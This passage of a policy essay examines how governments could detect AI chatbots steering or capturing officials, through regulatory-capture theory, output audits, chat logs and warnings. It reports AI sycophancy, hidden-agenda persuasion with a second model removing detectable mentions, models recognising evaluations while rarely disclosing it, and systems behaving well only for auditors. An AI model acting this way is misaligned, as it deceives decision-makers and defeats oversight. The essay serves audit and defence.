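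*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) allows for cases like this, because it treats deception as only one kind of manipulation and does not require false beliefs. Every briefing leaves something out, and a lobbyist's leaves out a great deal, but she knows that a lobbyist argues for one side and can discount the brief. Leaving facts out becomes manipulative when the chatbot presents an advocate's case to her as a neutral summary. Her office can test how much the omissions mattered by showing her the missing facts. If she changes her mind, the omissions had probably kept her on that side.

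The chatbot flattered a plan that was the leader's own, so a search for outside direction would find nothing. She would probably have approved the plan without the chatbot. The flattery still exploits a weakness, and it did damage if a candid answer would have stopped her. "Steering" is a slightly misleading word for this, because the chatbot made it harder for her to change course but didn't choose the course. Like other unintended steering, the flattery can still lead to capture if it lasts.

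**Better decisions without checking.** This is the hardest case. Suppose she used to get 85% of routine applications right, and now gets 95% right by accepting whatever the chatbot recommends. Nothing is hidden, she has lost nothing so far, and trusting a reliable source is normally sensible. None of the criteria gives a clear reason to call this manipulation.

A test for manipulation can't serve as a test for capture, because either can happen without the other. A minister who was manipulated once with selected facts might never use the chatbot again. Another minister, whose chatbot has always told her the truth, could still be captured if she would go on accepting its recommendations after an update had cut its accuracy to 70%. Her record can't show whether she would while the chatbot is performing well, but deliberately planting errors in its recommendations could.

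### Carpenter's standard for proving capture

Scholars of regulation have argued for decades about how to prove that an industry has captured its regulator. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, thinks they have usually accepted too little evidence. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), he points out that many studies find a correlation between an agency's decisions and the industry's wishes, but few can show that capture explains it. The industry's interest may have coincided with the public's.

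Carpenter set out a stricter standard with his Harvard colleague David Moss in the introduction to the same book. According to Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, a claim of capture should do three things:

- offer a model of the public interest that is specific enough for others to show it is wrong
- show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's
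- show that the industry intended this shift, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it

Evidence that someone had a motive to steer a decision, or benefited from it, does not prove that they steered it. One example of weak evidence is an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railroads. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer predicted this. A memo in which an AI company predicted that ministers would come to depend on its chatbot would be similarly weak evidence that the chatbot had steered them.

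Very few cases meet the standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former American airline regulator, probably comes closest, but they find the proof of the industry's intent and action incomplete even there.

For the energy minister, the benchmark would be her own aims, preferably as written down before she began using the chatbot, which might have changed them. Her ministry could be judged against a firmer benchmark. In an essay republished by ProMarket, Carpenter suggests comparing an agency's policy with the intent of the laws it carries out. If the law on grid connections gives priority to households and the ministry repeatedly gives it to data centres, anyone can check that the ministry has departed from the law.

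Carpenter and Moss define capture as a consistent or repeated redirection of policy, so a single decision would not be enough to show a shift. Identifying who gained would not be enough either. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some. For example, any decision that favours data centres will benefit AI companies, whether or not a chatbot influenced it.

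Intent is the part of the standard that fits AI least well. If a supplier secretly instructed the chatbot to be biased, the instruction would be strong evidence of intent, and an audit might reveal it. If the chatbot pursued an aim that nobody gave it, an investigator would have to argue that an AI can have something like intent. If the chatbot only flattered her, there was no intent, so she could not count as captured, however dependent she became.

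Carpenter and Moss discuss a similar problem with "cultural capture", in which regulators come to think like the industry, perhaps without noticing. They still require evidence that firms set out to shape the regulators' thinking. They accept that this will miss some real cases, because they believe people currently diagnose capture far too often.

Requiring intent is sensible for anyone accusing a company. It is less suitable for a minister's own office, which needs to know whether her judgement still works, even if nobody meant to impair it. But dropping the requirement would make it easier to mistake coincidence for capture. To compensate, the office could demand better evidence of cause, which is easier to get for an AI than for a lobbyist. It can assign AI assistants at random, or restore missing facts and see whether a decision changes. It should also require evidence that her decisions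 had stopped responding to contrary information. Under this test, a flattered minister could count as captured even if nobody intended it, but a suspicious pattern in her decisions would not be enough.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Capture is weak when special interests reduce the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. This distinction is also useful for AI advice. If the minister who stopped checking still makes better decisions than she did without the chatbot, any capture is weak so far, and the sensible remedy is to restore the checks and keep using the chatbot.

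## Does examining the AI and the record of its use work better than watching people?

Examining a chatbot is a better way to detect its bias than watching the people who use it, because an auditor can ask it the same question a thousand times and change one thing at a time, which nobody can do with a minister's decisions. But an audit alone can't show capture, since a leader might ignore a biased chatbot or blindly follow a balanced one. Records of how officials used the answers provide some of the missing evidence.

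### Why auditors can start with the answers

An AI system can covertly persuade people only through what it produces. If a supplier wants its chatbot to win an energy minister over to data centres, the bias must affect which facts the chatbot includes, their order, its recommendations or its drafts. Someone watching the minister has to separate the chatbot's effect from that of lobbyists, colleagues and events, but an auditor who reads the chatbot's answers can ignore most of those other influences.

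Audits should also raise fewer false alarms, because a government has far fewer AI systems than officials. An indicator with a 5% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 250 of 5,000 officials. An audit of ten AI systems with the same rate would produce one false alarm every two rounds on average. The auditors could then repeat the test with new questions before anyone came under suspicion.

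The argument is weaker for AI agents, which can steer an organisation without persuading anybody. An agent that ranks bids for a contract may never say anything misleading, so auditors would have to check its rankings. Sycophancy is also easy to miss because it appears only when the user reveals an opinion, so a sycophantic chatbot would pass an audit that used only neutral questions.

### An audit, step by step

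Suppose auditors want to know whether the minister's chatbot has begun to favour data centres.

1. They write 40 questions of the kind her ministry really asks about grid connections. They fix the questions and the scoring rules before they see any answers.
2. They ask each question 25 times in separate conversations, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. This gives 1,000 answers.
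3. Readers who don't know which chatbot or month an answer came from mark whether it favours data centres.
4. The auditors repeat the exercise every few months, with chatbots from other suppliers, and with users who introduce themselves as a minister, a regulator or a student.
5. They test whether any difference is larger than chance would produce.

Say that 50% of the answers favoured data centres in June and 57% did in September. With n answers each time and an overall share p, the standard error of the difference is

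√(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is 0.535 and n is 1,000, so the standard error is about 2.2 percentage points. The rise of 7 points is 3.1 standard errors, which chance would produce about once in 600 audits if the chatbot had not changed. This would still be significant if the auditors tracked 20 subjects and corrected for that by requiring each result to be rarer than 1 in 400 (5% divided by 20).

This calculation shows only that the chatbot changed on these 40 questions. To claim that it changed on grid policy in general, the auditors should treat the questions as a sample. If the change varied between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be 20/√40, or 3.2 points. The same rise would then be only 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive if grid policy was the only subject they tested but too weak if it was one of 20. Adding new questions would help much more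 than asking the same ones more often.

An AI model could mark the answers more cheaply than people, but its mistakes would hide part of the change. In the test by Srivastav and colleagues, GPT-5.4 caught 73% of answers with a hidden agenda and wrongly flagged 10% of clean ones. At those error rates, a true rise of 7 points would look like a rise of about 4.4 (7 × (0.73 − 0.10)). The auditors would then need about two and a half times as many answers to detect it as reliably.

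If all the chatbots moved by about 7 points, the cause may be a new report on the electricity grid. If only one moved, the auditors have a reason to ask its supplier what changed in September, though the explanation may be innocent, such as a general update to the model.

### Grok and subtler biases

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated topics. Velez and colleagues give baseball and sinus treatments as examples. Outsiders noticed at once, without any statistics, because an answer about baseball shouldn't mention South African politics. One screenshot was good evidence that something had gone wrong, although it couldn't show who had caused it or why.

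A bias about data centres would be much harder to see in the minister's chats. Her questions about the grid make the subject relevant, and there is no agreed standard for how often or how favourably a neutral chatbot should mention it. Comparing June's chats with September's would also not reveal a bias that was there from the start.

A supplier can also remove the clumsiest attempts at steering. In the stealth experiment, Velez and colleagues used a second AI model to check whether each mention of basic income fitted the conversation. If the model rated a mention in the closing paragraph as forced, the system deleted that paragraph before the participant saw the answer. The arguments against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits, so a reader looking for obviously one-sided arguments might have thought them balanced.

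Even so, auditing the chatbot would have been far easier than watching the participants. The researchers had tested their hidden instruction by replaying real conversations from before the experiment and counting how often the chatbot raised basic income. Auditors could do the same, and at the rate seen in the experiment, about 3.4% of conversations, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one mention in 100 replayed conversations. They would still need to check whether an unmodified chatbot raised the subject as often. That would take hundreds of conversations, while detecting the effect on people's views would take about 27,000 people.

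Auditors can check some chatbot answers without defining neutrality. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots gave wrong facts about voting and recommended candidates before the American midterm elections. An auditor can check a voting deadline against the official one and count recommendations without deciding which candidate is better. For policy questions, supporters and opponents of the data-centre scheme could agree in advance on a list of the most relevant facts. Auditors could then count how many of each side's facts appear in the chatbot's summaries, which would also expose selective omission.

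### How a system treats decision-makers

A chatbot could be balanced on average and still steer a minister by treating her differently from everyone else. Kumarage and colleagues include this in their taxonomy as "leadership manipulation". The table lists tests a ministry could run, based on the three signs they give for it and on signs from two related entries.

| Sign | Possible test | Innocent explanation |
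| --- | --- | --- |
| Arguments fitted to the user's authority | Ask the same question as a minister and as a junior official, then compare the recommendations | A minister needs a shorter answer |
| Safety measures presented as needless | Ask for a summary of a review whose main findings engineers have already agreed | Some safety rules are excessive |
| Different facts for different people | Check each person's answer against the same list of facts | One of them asked a narrower question |
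| Important findings left out of a report | Ask follow-up questions to see whether the model knew about them | It was keeping the summary short |
| Trust built up and then used to ask for more | Read months of conversations for growing requests for access | The tool has earned a wider role |

Changes of tone or length are weak evidence of steering, because good advisers also adapt to their audience. Contradictory facts or recommendations would be more worrying. Auditors should also ask questions that give the chatbot a chance to expand its own role, such as whether it should have access to the ministry's payments.

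Gradual trust-building is the hardest of these to test in a laboratory. Kumarage and colleagues say this kind of influence often develops over long interactions, but their scenarios were single exchanges.

The scoring method also needs changing for this purpose, because one clear lie from a minister's chatbot about a safety review should be enough to start an inquiry. The checklists weight direct evidence, such as an explicit lie, at 1.0 and ambiguous signs at 0.7 to 0.75, so one lie on a list of a dozen items would normally fall below the 30% cut-off. The model with the lowest overall detection rate, 14%, still triggered at least one item in 26% of scenarios.

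### Answers that auditors never see

The minister's chatbot may give her and an auditor different answers, because many chatbots draw on earlier conversations and infer things about the user. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a document from their usual chatbot describing their preferences, so that a new chatbot could adapt to them from the start. An auditor with a fresh account would miss any bias that depends on the minister's history. Her office could let auditors test a copy of her account, including its memory, but they would then learn a good deal about her.

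Private systems are even harder to examine from outside. Bollinger and colleagues distinguish AI that runs in the cloud, inside other software, partly on an organisation's own machines, or entirely on them. The more of the system an organisation runs itself, the less outsiders can see. Bollinger and colleagues recommend collecting transcripts that users post publicly, a method they rate highly for both ease and value. That works for a popular chatbot like Grok, but few ministries will publish conversations with an internal system. For its own systems, a ministry can avoid the problem by requiring in the contract that independent auditors have access.

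Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. An examiner who relied on what a model writes about its suspicions would therefore miss most of them.

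The same problem appeared when Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of how far or in which direction this changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test could behave better than usual, but the 43% figure does not establish that this one did.

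The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. It mainly concerns agents that carry out long tasks, which developers often monitor by having another AI read their actions and reasoning. Chatbots that advise ministers pose a similar problem because a system with its own aims could give balanced answers to anyone who seemed to be an auditor.

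Test awareness matters less if a company has instructed its chatbot to favour data centres, because the chatbot would probably follow that instruction with auditors too, unless the company had told it to make exceptions. Auditors can also make their questions harder to recognise by replaying officials' real questions among the ministry's ordinary traffic, but they need records of those questions to do so.

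### Officials' chat logs as public records

Journalists and members of the public have begun to obtain such records under freedom-of-information laws. In January 2025 someone asked Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) for the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. The department withheld it (DSIT, *Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025). Another request asked only for the prompts and responses from his work as secretary of state, and the department disclosed those on 11 March (DSIT, *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history*, 2025).

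City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that Kyle had asked ChatGPT which podcasts would reach a wide audience, what terms such as "antimatter" meant, and why small businesses were slow to adopt AI. The question about small businesses is the most relevant to steering, because it concerned his department's policy and AI companies gain if more businesses buy AI. However, the question alone is not evidence that the answer influenced him.

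Britain's information regulator, the ICO, has since set out the general rule in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*. If staff use AI for work and the authority holds the records, the prompts and answers are subject to freedom of information law. If the tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority must search the tool. The ICO also tells authorities to move official information from the tool into their own records system.

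*Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (Sanford, 2025) describes what may be the largest release so far. Sanford's newsrooms asked nearly a dozen cities in Washington State for two years of ChatGPT logs and received thousands of pages, with the most complete records coming from Bellingham and Everett. Most of the logs were mundane, but some showed how AI text entered official documents. About half the sentences in a letter from Bellingham's mayor, Kim Lund, fully or partly matched ChatGPT's draft. In Everett, a member of Mayor Cassie Franklin's administration used a three-sentence prompt to have ChatGPT write her entire letter urging a congressman to support a bill on police drones. Franklin could not remember whether staff had told her that AI wrote it.

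### What a log can and cannot prove

A log is better evidence than the wording of a finished text because it shows what the official asked for. In the drone case, the prompt could show whether the city's staff had already chosen to back the bill or had asked ChatGPT what to think. Another Everett employee uploaded a draft law on tenants' rights and asked the chatbot which policy questions the city should consider. The answer could have shaped the city's agenda before anyone wrote anything, and a text detector could not have revealed this.

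Logs can also show officials checking the AI's answers. Everett's staff asked ChatGPT to summarise public comments on a city plan, and its summary of a group of 29 comments included "significant concerns" about rapid development. One employee, who had read the comments, replied that their tone was mostly supportive of more housing and asked whether the analysis was correct. An auditor could count such corrections across an office, but would need planted errors or the original documents to find mistakes that nobody noticed.

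Sometimes the log shows the user steering the AI. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* describes a later story about an employee who allegedly used ChatGPT to favour one company for a city contract. Bellingham opened an investigation. If the allegation is true, the employee had already made the decision and used the chatbot to carry it out, but someone who saw only the biased contract documents might have blamed the AI.

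A complete log can't show what an official would have decided without the chatbot, and it may not show what she used of the chatbot's output. An Everett employee had ChatGPT write a speech for the mayor to give at a transport meeting, but a video shows that the speech given was only vaguely similar to ChatGPT's version.

Missing logs are weak evidence that a leader did not use AI. The Washington requests returned no conversations from elected officials, but Lund had used both ChatGPT and Claude. She said nothing was saved because she wasn't logged in. She considered the work "transitory", and says she now logs in. The Scottish Government's *Scottish Ministers usage of ChatGPT* reports no logged attempts by ministers to reach ChatGPT from government devices. But the government keeps those access logs for only six months, and they would not cover a minister's own phone.

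### Disclosure rules

Auditors could use labels to identify which AI system to examine. The Inter-Parliamentary Union advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the name and version of the tool. Suvanto and colleagues quote this guidance alongside similar British advice to government employees, and note that such rules are usually recommendations. The version number is especially useful because an auditor could put the same questions to the model that helped write the document, if the supplier has not yet replaced it.

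So far, few officials seem to follow such advice. Suvanto and colleagues found no disclosures in the parliamentary texts they searched, and Sanford found none in the records he reviewed. Everett had told its staff in July 2024 to label AI material released for public policy decisions, but they did not do so consistently.

Lund doubts that labels will be necessary in the long run, because "AI is becoming everywhere all the time". She has a point about simple labels, since readers would learn little from them if every document carried one. A more useful label would show whether AI corrected the style, summarised the evidence or proposed the policy. An energy ministry might need that detail only for major decisions, since staff who must fill in a form for every email will probably stop doing it.

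### Privacy, candour and honest use

People tell chatbots things they would not put in an official record. In the Washington logs, users asked for help with job applications, advice on managing an employee with ADHD, and a polite way to decline a birthday party invitation. One asked how to tell whether a colleague was addicted to AI. The cities redacted some material, such as details of an active police investigation, but even a well-redacted log can expose staff who have done nothing wrong.

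Ministers also need room to test bad ideas. An energy minister might ask a chatbot for the best case against her own policy, which is a healthy use of it. If a newspaper later printed the question as proof that she doubted the policy, she might not ask again, or she might switch to a private phone or use a chatbot without logging in. A rule requiring every conversation to be published could therefore reduce honest use and leave auditors with the least revealing conversations.

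A ministry could keep logs of work conversations in its own system without publishing them, and let an independent auditor read a random sample under the same confidentiality rules as other advice to ministers. For many tests, the auditor would need only the questions, without names. A hostile government that obtained the archive could still learn what ministers worry about, so the ministry should delete routine material on a fixed schedule. The public would see less than under full disclosure, but this arrangement would probably produce more honest evidence.

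### Protections that need no accusation

Some protections work the same way whether or not anybody is steering the minister, so a government can apply them to everyone. The simplest is advice from people who have not consulted the same AI system. The evidence for it is indirect. In an experiment by Parra-Moyano and colleagues, for example, executives forecast better after talking to peers than after consulting ChatGPT. No experiment described here has tested whether a trusted human adviser protects a serving official from a biased chatbot.

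If the minister writes down a provisional view before opening the chatbot, the record can help show whether she changed her mind, but writing it doesn't seem to protect her much from being persuaded. Participants in the main persuasion experiments also recorded their views first, and the AI still moved them. Those experiments had no comparison group that skipped this step, so recording may have reduced the effect somewhat. The record is mainly useful for prompting her staff to ask what changed her mind.

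Short warnings have the best direct evidence. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some read a paragraph explaining that people can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. Everyone then talked to a model that tried to change their view on a political subject. Overall, the warning cut the change in views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The general warning reduced the change by 1.8 points on a 100-point scale in the first experiment, which was about housing, and by 3.2 points in the second, which covered 15 subjects. The second result narrowly missed statistical significance on its own.

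Telling people which side the model would argue for worked no better than the general warning. This helps ministries, which usually won't know the direction of any bias. The warning had no significant effect on trust in AI in general, so it need not put officials off using AI.

Orchinik and Rand tested open political persuasion immediately after the warning. A minister who hears a similar warning may have forgotten it months later, and a passing remark in a summary is harder to recognise as persuasion than an argument. After reading that a chatbot might try to change their minds, some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that it had. The experiments did not test whether the warning also made people resist accurate corrections, which matters because officials need to keep accepting good advice.

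Longer training may help too. The 2026 study *Train Yourself as an LLM* had people play the role of a language model in a roughly 15-minute exercise, which reduced their odds of being persuaded by AI. The exercise also raised their AI literacy scores, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion. A ministry should therefore not assume that staff who do well on an AI literacy questionnaire are protected.

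*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) argues that people need practice with AI failures as well as facts about them. It draws on research in which exposure to weakened forms of manipulation helped people resist later attempts, including attempts that used techniques the training had not covered. Applying this to AI is still mostly theoretical. A ministry that plants errors in its AI's recommendations could try it with little extra effort, by showing officials which errors they missed and testing whether they catch more next time.
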